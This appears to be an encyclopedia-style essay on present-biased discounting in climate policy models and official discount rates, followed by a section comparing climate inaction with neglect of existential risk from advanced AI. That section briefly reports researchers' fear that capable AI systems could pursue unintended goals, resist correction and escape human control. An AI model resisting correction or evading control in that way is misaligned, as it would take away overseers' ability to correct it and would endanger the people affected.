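Karp keeps the long-run discount rate fixed and lowers β. His regulators choose emissions decade by decade, and the damage depends on the accumulated stock. With a long-run rate of 3 per cent a year and an extra 2 per cent during the first decade (a β of 0.82), the stock settles between 84 and 88 per cent of its unregulated level, which is higher than the same regulators would allow with β at 1. The result is a range because each regulator's best choice depends on what it expects later ones to do. A regulator who could dictate all future policy would allow more emissions at first than in any of these outcomes but end with less pollution. It would prefer the larger cuts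 to start with its successors, much as the present-biased agent in the first section would vote for a law that takes effect next year.

Expectations matter even more in Karp and Tsur's model of catastrophe. Each year there is a chance of a climate disaster that would permanently cut income by a known share, and that chance rises with the stock of greenhouse gases. Each government either pays to stabilise the stock or carries on as usual. Every government stabilises if the cost is low, and none does if it is very high. For a range of costs in between, permanent action and permanent inaction are both stable. This is because keeping the risk low this year is worth more if later governments will also keep it low, so a government has more reason to act if it expects its successors to act.

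For some costs, governments may also carry on as usual for a time and then stabilise for good, which cannot happen in this model at a constant rate. Karp and Tsur find that short-sighted governments can do too much as well as too little, judged by which of the two policies the first government would pick if it had to choose one for ever. A government may stabilise only because it expects the others to, when it would have preferred that nobody did. The discount rate also still matters when the disaster is large. *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy*, a review of the field, rejects as unfounded the claim that the risk of catastrophe overwhelms discounting.

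Gerlagh and Liski begin with a constant pure rate of time preference of 2 per cent, which reproduces Nordhaus's carbon price. They then lower the long-run rate and raise the short-run rate just enough to leave the share of output that people save unchanged.

| Short-run pure rate | Long-run pure rate | Share of output saved | Carbon price in 2010, € per tonne of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 25% | 8.4 |
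| 2.35% | 1% | 25% | 16.1 |
| 2.55% | 0.5% | 25% | 29.5 |
| 2.7% | 0.1% | 25% | 116.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 30% | 151.8 |

The price rises by a factor of 14 from the first row to the fourth. In the published version, *Consistent climate policies* (2018), the factor is 20, measured against a benchmark in which capital and climate investments earn the same return.

Each generation in the model wants the next one to save more for those who come after. If it leaves factories and roads, the next generation will spend part of the extra income on itself. A cleaner atmosphere is much harder to use up, because in the model warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide peaks 60 to 70 years after the emission, and about 16 per cent of emissions never leave the air. Cutting emissions therefore works as a commitment device that carries wealth past the next generation to later ones, and the present generation will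 pay extra for that. The return on ordinary capital is then a poor guide to the value of climate policy, which weakens Nordhaus's argument from opportunity cost.

In these results, present bias lowers the carbon price. The last two rows have the same long-run rate and differ only in the extra discounting of the near future, which lowers the price from €151.8 to €116.4, or by 23 per cent. The large rise further up the table comes from cutting the long-run rate to a twentieth of its original value, and more than half of that rise comes in the final step from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. The high short-run rate keeps saving realistic as the long-run rate falls. Iverson and Karp (2017), in *Carbon taxes and climate commitment with non-constant time preference*, likewise point out that a model with a constant rate can match observed saving or reflect concern for distant generations, but not both.

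It is harder to establish whether people have such a low long-run rate. Gerlagh and Liski cite a survey of 376 people, who would pay as much to prevent the loss of an ecosystem in 150 years as in 60. This could reflect a rate near zero at long delays, or respondents who gave little thought to the difference between two remote dates.

Li, Wong and Zhao (2026), in *Mitigating Climate Risk in a Present-Biased World*, most clearly separate the effect of present bias from that of the long-run discount rate. Their households have a present-bias factor (β) of 0.78, a "present" that lasts ten years on average and a long-run rate of 2.8 per cent. Making the present shorter, which strengthens the bias, hardly changes the best carbon tax. Future damage counts for less, which would lower the tax. But biased households also consume more today, so giving up a little consumption reduces their welfare less,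 and this almost cancels the first effect. Small changes in the long-run rate change the best tax drastically.

The same model gives a rough estimate of how much harm the bias does. With no climate policy, climate damage eventually takes 0.59 percentage points a year off growth. A planner with the same bias as the households reduces that to 0.37, and an unbiased planner to 0.34. Most of the avoidable damage arises because no firm gains from cutting its own emissions, and present bias adds comparatively little. The split depends on the damage function. The model also assumes that the planner carries out the best policy, so it does not cover governments that announce a tax and then postpone it.

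Iverson and Karp calculate that the power to bind later governments to a climate policy is worth almost nothing to the first generation if it lasts a few decades, but a great deal if it lasts more than a century. This is because governments close together in time disagree little, and serious disagreement takes several generations to develop. Since no parliament can bind its successors for a century, Iverson and Karp think the search for a way to make such a commitment is probably futile.

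### Rates in official use

In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the social cost of carbon at about $190 a tonne for emissions in 2020, using a near-term discount rate of 2 per cent. An executive order of 20 January 2025 disbanded the group that set estimates for the whole federal government and directed the agency to consider abandoning the measure. That May the White House instructed agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute required it.

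A further order, on 31 January, restored the 2003 edition of Circular A-4, the federal guide to cost-benefit analysis. Its standard discount rates are 3 and 7 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the 2023 edition. With yearly compounding, $1 million of damage a century from now is worth $138,000 today at 2 per cent, $52,000 at 3 per cent and about $1,150 at 7 per cent. But the 2003 edition lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations.

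In 2025 the standard discount rate in the Green Book, the British Treasury's appraisal guide, was 3.5 per cent, derived from the Ramsey rule. It comprised 0.5 per cent for pure time preference, 1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe and 2 per cent for growth, with η at 1. The rate fell to 3 per cent after 30 years and 2.5 per cent after 75, and reached 1 per cent after 300. The Treasury, like Weitzman, justified the decline by uncertainty about the future. Under this schedule, £1 million of damage in a century is worth about £51,000 today, compared with £32,000 at a constant 3.5 per cent. However, the years are counted from the date of each appraisal, so the schedule can still produce the preference reversals of hyperbolic discounting.

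Since 2009, the British government has based its carbon values on the estimated cost of meeting its own emissions targets, rather than on the social cost of carbon. This method gave a central value of £260 a tonne for 2025, in 2020 prices. The ethical judgement about future generations then affects the carbon value mainly through the choice of target, and the discount rate has much less influence.

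## The parallel with existential risk and advanced AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Some researchers fear that very capable AI systems could pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction. Several writers argue that people neglect existential risks because prevention requires sacrifices now, while the benefits come later. Others explain inaction on climate change in much the same way.

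### Who draws the parallel

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill begin with governments' failure to respond to climate change, then list causes of political short-termism. These include impatience, procrastination, elections, a tendency to respond to vivid risks, and the lack of devices that would hold governments to their promises. John and MacAskill say there is broad consensus that political actors discount the future simply because it comes later, but little consensus on the "strength, shape, and malleability" of that preference. Hyperbolic and exponential discounting differ in the shape of that preference, so the list does not show that hyperbolic discounting in particular is to blame.

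The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, describes the benefits of reducing extinction risk as "delayed and diffuse" and the costs as "immediate and concentrated". But Leigh's explanation relies on causes that would exist even in a population with no present bias: countries free-ride on one another, unborn people have no vote, and voters rarely reward a government for a disaster that did not happen. Writers on AI risk forums sometimes name hyperbolic discounting explicitly, but they tend to assert the connection without measuring anyone's present bias in decisions about AI.

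### Immediate costs and the distance of the harm

The first part of the parallel holds well. A developer that holds back a model for more testing loses revenue at once and may fall behind a competitor, and present bias would make that loss seem larger. But the same companies spend heavily on research and data centres that will pay off only years later, which a strongly present-biased company would also put off. The Australian Treasury lecture has a simpler explanation for why developers would put off testing but not these investments: they keep much of the gain from more capable systems, while most of the gain from safer ones goes to everyone else.

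Hyperbolic discounting applies to AI risk only if the danger is far off. After AI researchers and executives signed a public statement about extinction, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) suggested that most signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet". By September 2026, some prominent researchers were warning of danger within years. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Others allow more time, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who gives a 10 to 20 per cent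 chance of extinction within thirty years, according to Chatonsky (2026) in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*.

At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, harm in ten years keeps 61 per cent of its weight, compared with 0.7 per cent for harm in a century. Hardisty and Weber's participants discounted somewhat faster, but they still gave dirty air ten years away about half the weight of dirty air now. So if the danger from AI is a decade away, discounting explains little of any neglect of it.

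A nearby danger also gives people less reason to procrastinate, because each year of delay forfeits more of the benefit of acting. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 in its first year and would prevent harm worth 40, with the danger spread evenly over the next ten years. Waiting a year forfeits 4 of the benefit. A naive agent with a β of 0.75 and a δ of 1 values acting now at −10 + 0.75 × 40 = 20 and acting next year at 0.75 × (36 − 10) = 19.5, so the agent acts now. If the same danger is spread evenly over a century, waiting forfeits only 0.4. Acting next year is then worth 22.2 to the agent, who postpones. Present bias therefore explains delay better for slow dangers than for fast ones, though the agent would also postpone acting on the ten-year danger if the safeguard cost more than 12.

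Many people already say they are worried. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In a later poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk of this (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). More than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026). These figures suggest that the public does not dismiss the danger as remote, although, like the survey answers on disaster prevention, they do not show that people would pay to reduce it.

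Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes three online experiments by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were much more concerned about present problems such as bias and job losses than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about present problems. Discounting could produce this ranking, but so could a belief that job losses are much more likely than extinction. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to change the date of the harm and keep its probability fixed.

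Inattention is another possible explanation. *AI risks slip out of mind*, a forum post, describes one person's experience of studying the arguments about AI risk for nine months and still forgetting them in ordinary life. People can forget a danger five years away as easily as one fifty years away.

### Learning from mistakes

Someone who has put off exercise for months may notice the pattern and sign up for a class that charges for missed sessions. But nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, and the Australian Treasury lecture gives this as a reason to do more about uncertain risks. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) adds that people easily dismiss a risk that has never materialised, and nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species.

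This differs from climate change, where damage arrives repeatedly. But a government can discover that it procrastinates well before any catastrophe, for example by noticing that it promises AI safety rules every year and never introduces them. Experience also doesn't always help. The Treasury lecture lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings, yet many rich countries entered the COVID-19 pandemic without enough protective equipment or tests. John and MacAskill suggest that some decision-makers may have drawn the wrong lesson from earlier outbreaks by assuming that the new virus posed similar risks to SARS and MERS.

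### What self-interest would justify

The usual moral case for preventing extinction appeals to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) leaves these people out of its calculation. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety measures. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person.

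The right amount to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, there is a single 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

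Jones discounts the future at only 1 per cent a year. If the rate is 5 per cent a year up to the date of the danger, his equation gives an optimal spending share of about 11.5 per cent of GDP instead of 15.8. Also applying a β of 0.75 to everything after the decade lowers the share to just over 8 per cent. Impatience on this scale would roughly halve the spending but not make it negligible.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar argument about governments. They begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent risk of full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the combined risk is about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade at a constant rate. They define a global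 catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of under 9 billion. An American alive today therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify far more prevention, even if future generations did not matter. They also think this approach suits a democracy better than policy based on concern for future people, which would impose extreme costs on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. That concern would still be needed to justify some measures, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover, because these do little for anyone alive today.

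No historical record can confirm the probabilities behind these calculations. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three and acknowledge that the worst of the danger may be more than a decade away. But if the figures are even roughly right, people who cared only about themselves would want much more prevention than they have. Free-riding, distrust and disbelief could each produce this neglect, even among perfectly patient people who care about future generations.

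### Does fear of extinction weaken prevention?

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, which seems to contradict Jones. They leave present bias aside and look at how the risk of death affects discounting. In their model, humanity has a chance M of dying out in each period, and each person has a separate chance m of dying. A selfish person gives welfare in the next period (1 − M)(1 − m) times the weight of welfare now. For someone who cares equally about descendants, births in a stable population make up for individual deaths, so the weight is 1 − M. M remains because there would be no descendants after extinction. Anyone who comes to believe that M is higher will therefore discount the future more.

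The effect is modest. Believing in a 10 per cent chance of extinction over the next decade adds about one percentage point to the yearly discount rate. For someone who already discounts at 5 per cent a year, this lowers the weight of welfare in ten years from 61 to 55 per cent of the weight of welfare today.

The conclusion about prevention does not follow from the model, because M is fixed in the model and nobody can spend money to reduce it. A higher M makes a pension or a new railway less attractive, since these pay off only if humanity survives, but prevention lowers M. In Jones's model, where spending reduces the risk, the best share of GDP to spend on prevention rises from 8.3 to 15.8 to 23.2 per cent as the risk rises from 0.5 to 1 to 2 per cent. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe would lower the risk, but that exception covers any prevention worth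 paying for.

The paradox is stronger when the danger is permanent, because surviving one disaster is worth less if another is likely to follow. If the risk of extinction is 0.2 per cent every year, humanity can expect to last about 500 more years, and halving the risk adds another 500. If the risk is 2 per cent, humanity can expect about 50 years, and halving the risk adds only 50. But someone who also discounts future welfare at 5 per cent a year would value the first halving at about 0.4 years of present welfare and the second at about 2.4. For this person, the paradox returns only if a given effort removes the same amount of risk whatever the starting level. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is then worth about 0.4 years at the lower risk and about 0.2 at the higher.

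### Giving up a technology in advance

Some people concerned about AI conjecture that countries would find it easier to give up a dangerous technology while its benefits are still distant. The β–δ model shows how this could happen. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in the year of its release and an expected harm of 12 a year later, with β at 0.75 and δ at 1. Several years before the release, a government would value it at 0.75 × (10 − 12) = −1.5 and agree to a ban. In the year of release, the government would value it at 10 − 0.75 × 12 = 1 and want to go ahead. An early ban would therefore help only if it were still binding when the technology was ready.

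A distant danger can also make a ban harder to achieve, since people may not yet believe in it. Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies, thought of superhuman AI as a matter for his grandchildren until about 2025. Many existing uses of AI already bring benefits. In the YouGov survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. So the conjecture, if it is right, applies mainly to systems nobody has built yet.

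### Doubts about the risk itself

Calling low concern a bias assumes that the risk deserves more attention than it gets. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, think extinction caused by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and maintenance, and could do without them only in a fully automated economy. They expect people to see such an economy coming and to have many chances to intervene. They compare the risk to an asteroid strike, which society gives low priority because it is improbable. They also worry that attention to extinction will distract regulators from surveillance and disinformation.

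If they are right, low concern is a sound judgement of probability that a patient person with no present bias would share. Similarly, in Jones's model, the best amount to spend falls to zero if the risk in his main case is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

AI has advanced quickly since Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023. Chatonsky notes that AI systems now run experiments, and that in February 2026 OpenAI described one of its models as "instrumental in creating itself". This weakens any reassurance that the danger is far off, though AI still relies on people to build power stations and chip factories. Other critics accept more of the concern. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) the sole focus.

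Biases can also inflate concern. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a forum post by someone with a background in mathematics and computer science, describes the appeal of believing that one's work might save the universe from lifelessness. AI researchers disagree about the size of the risk. In a survey of 2,778 of them, reported in the Australian Treasury lecture, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance above 10 per cent.
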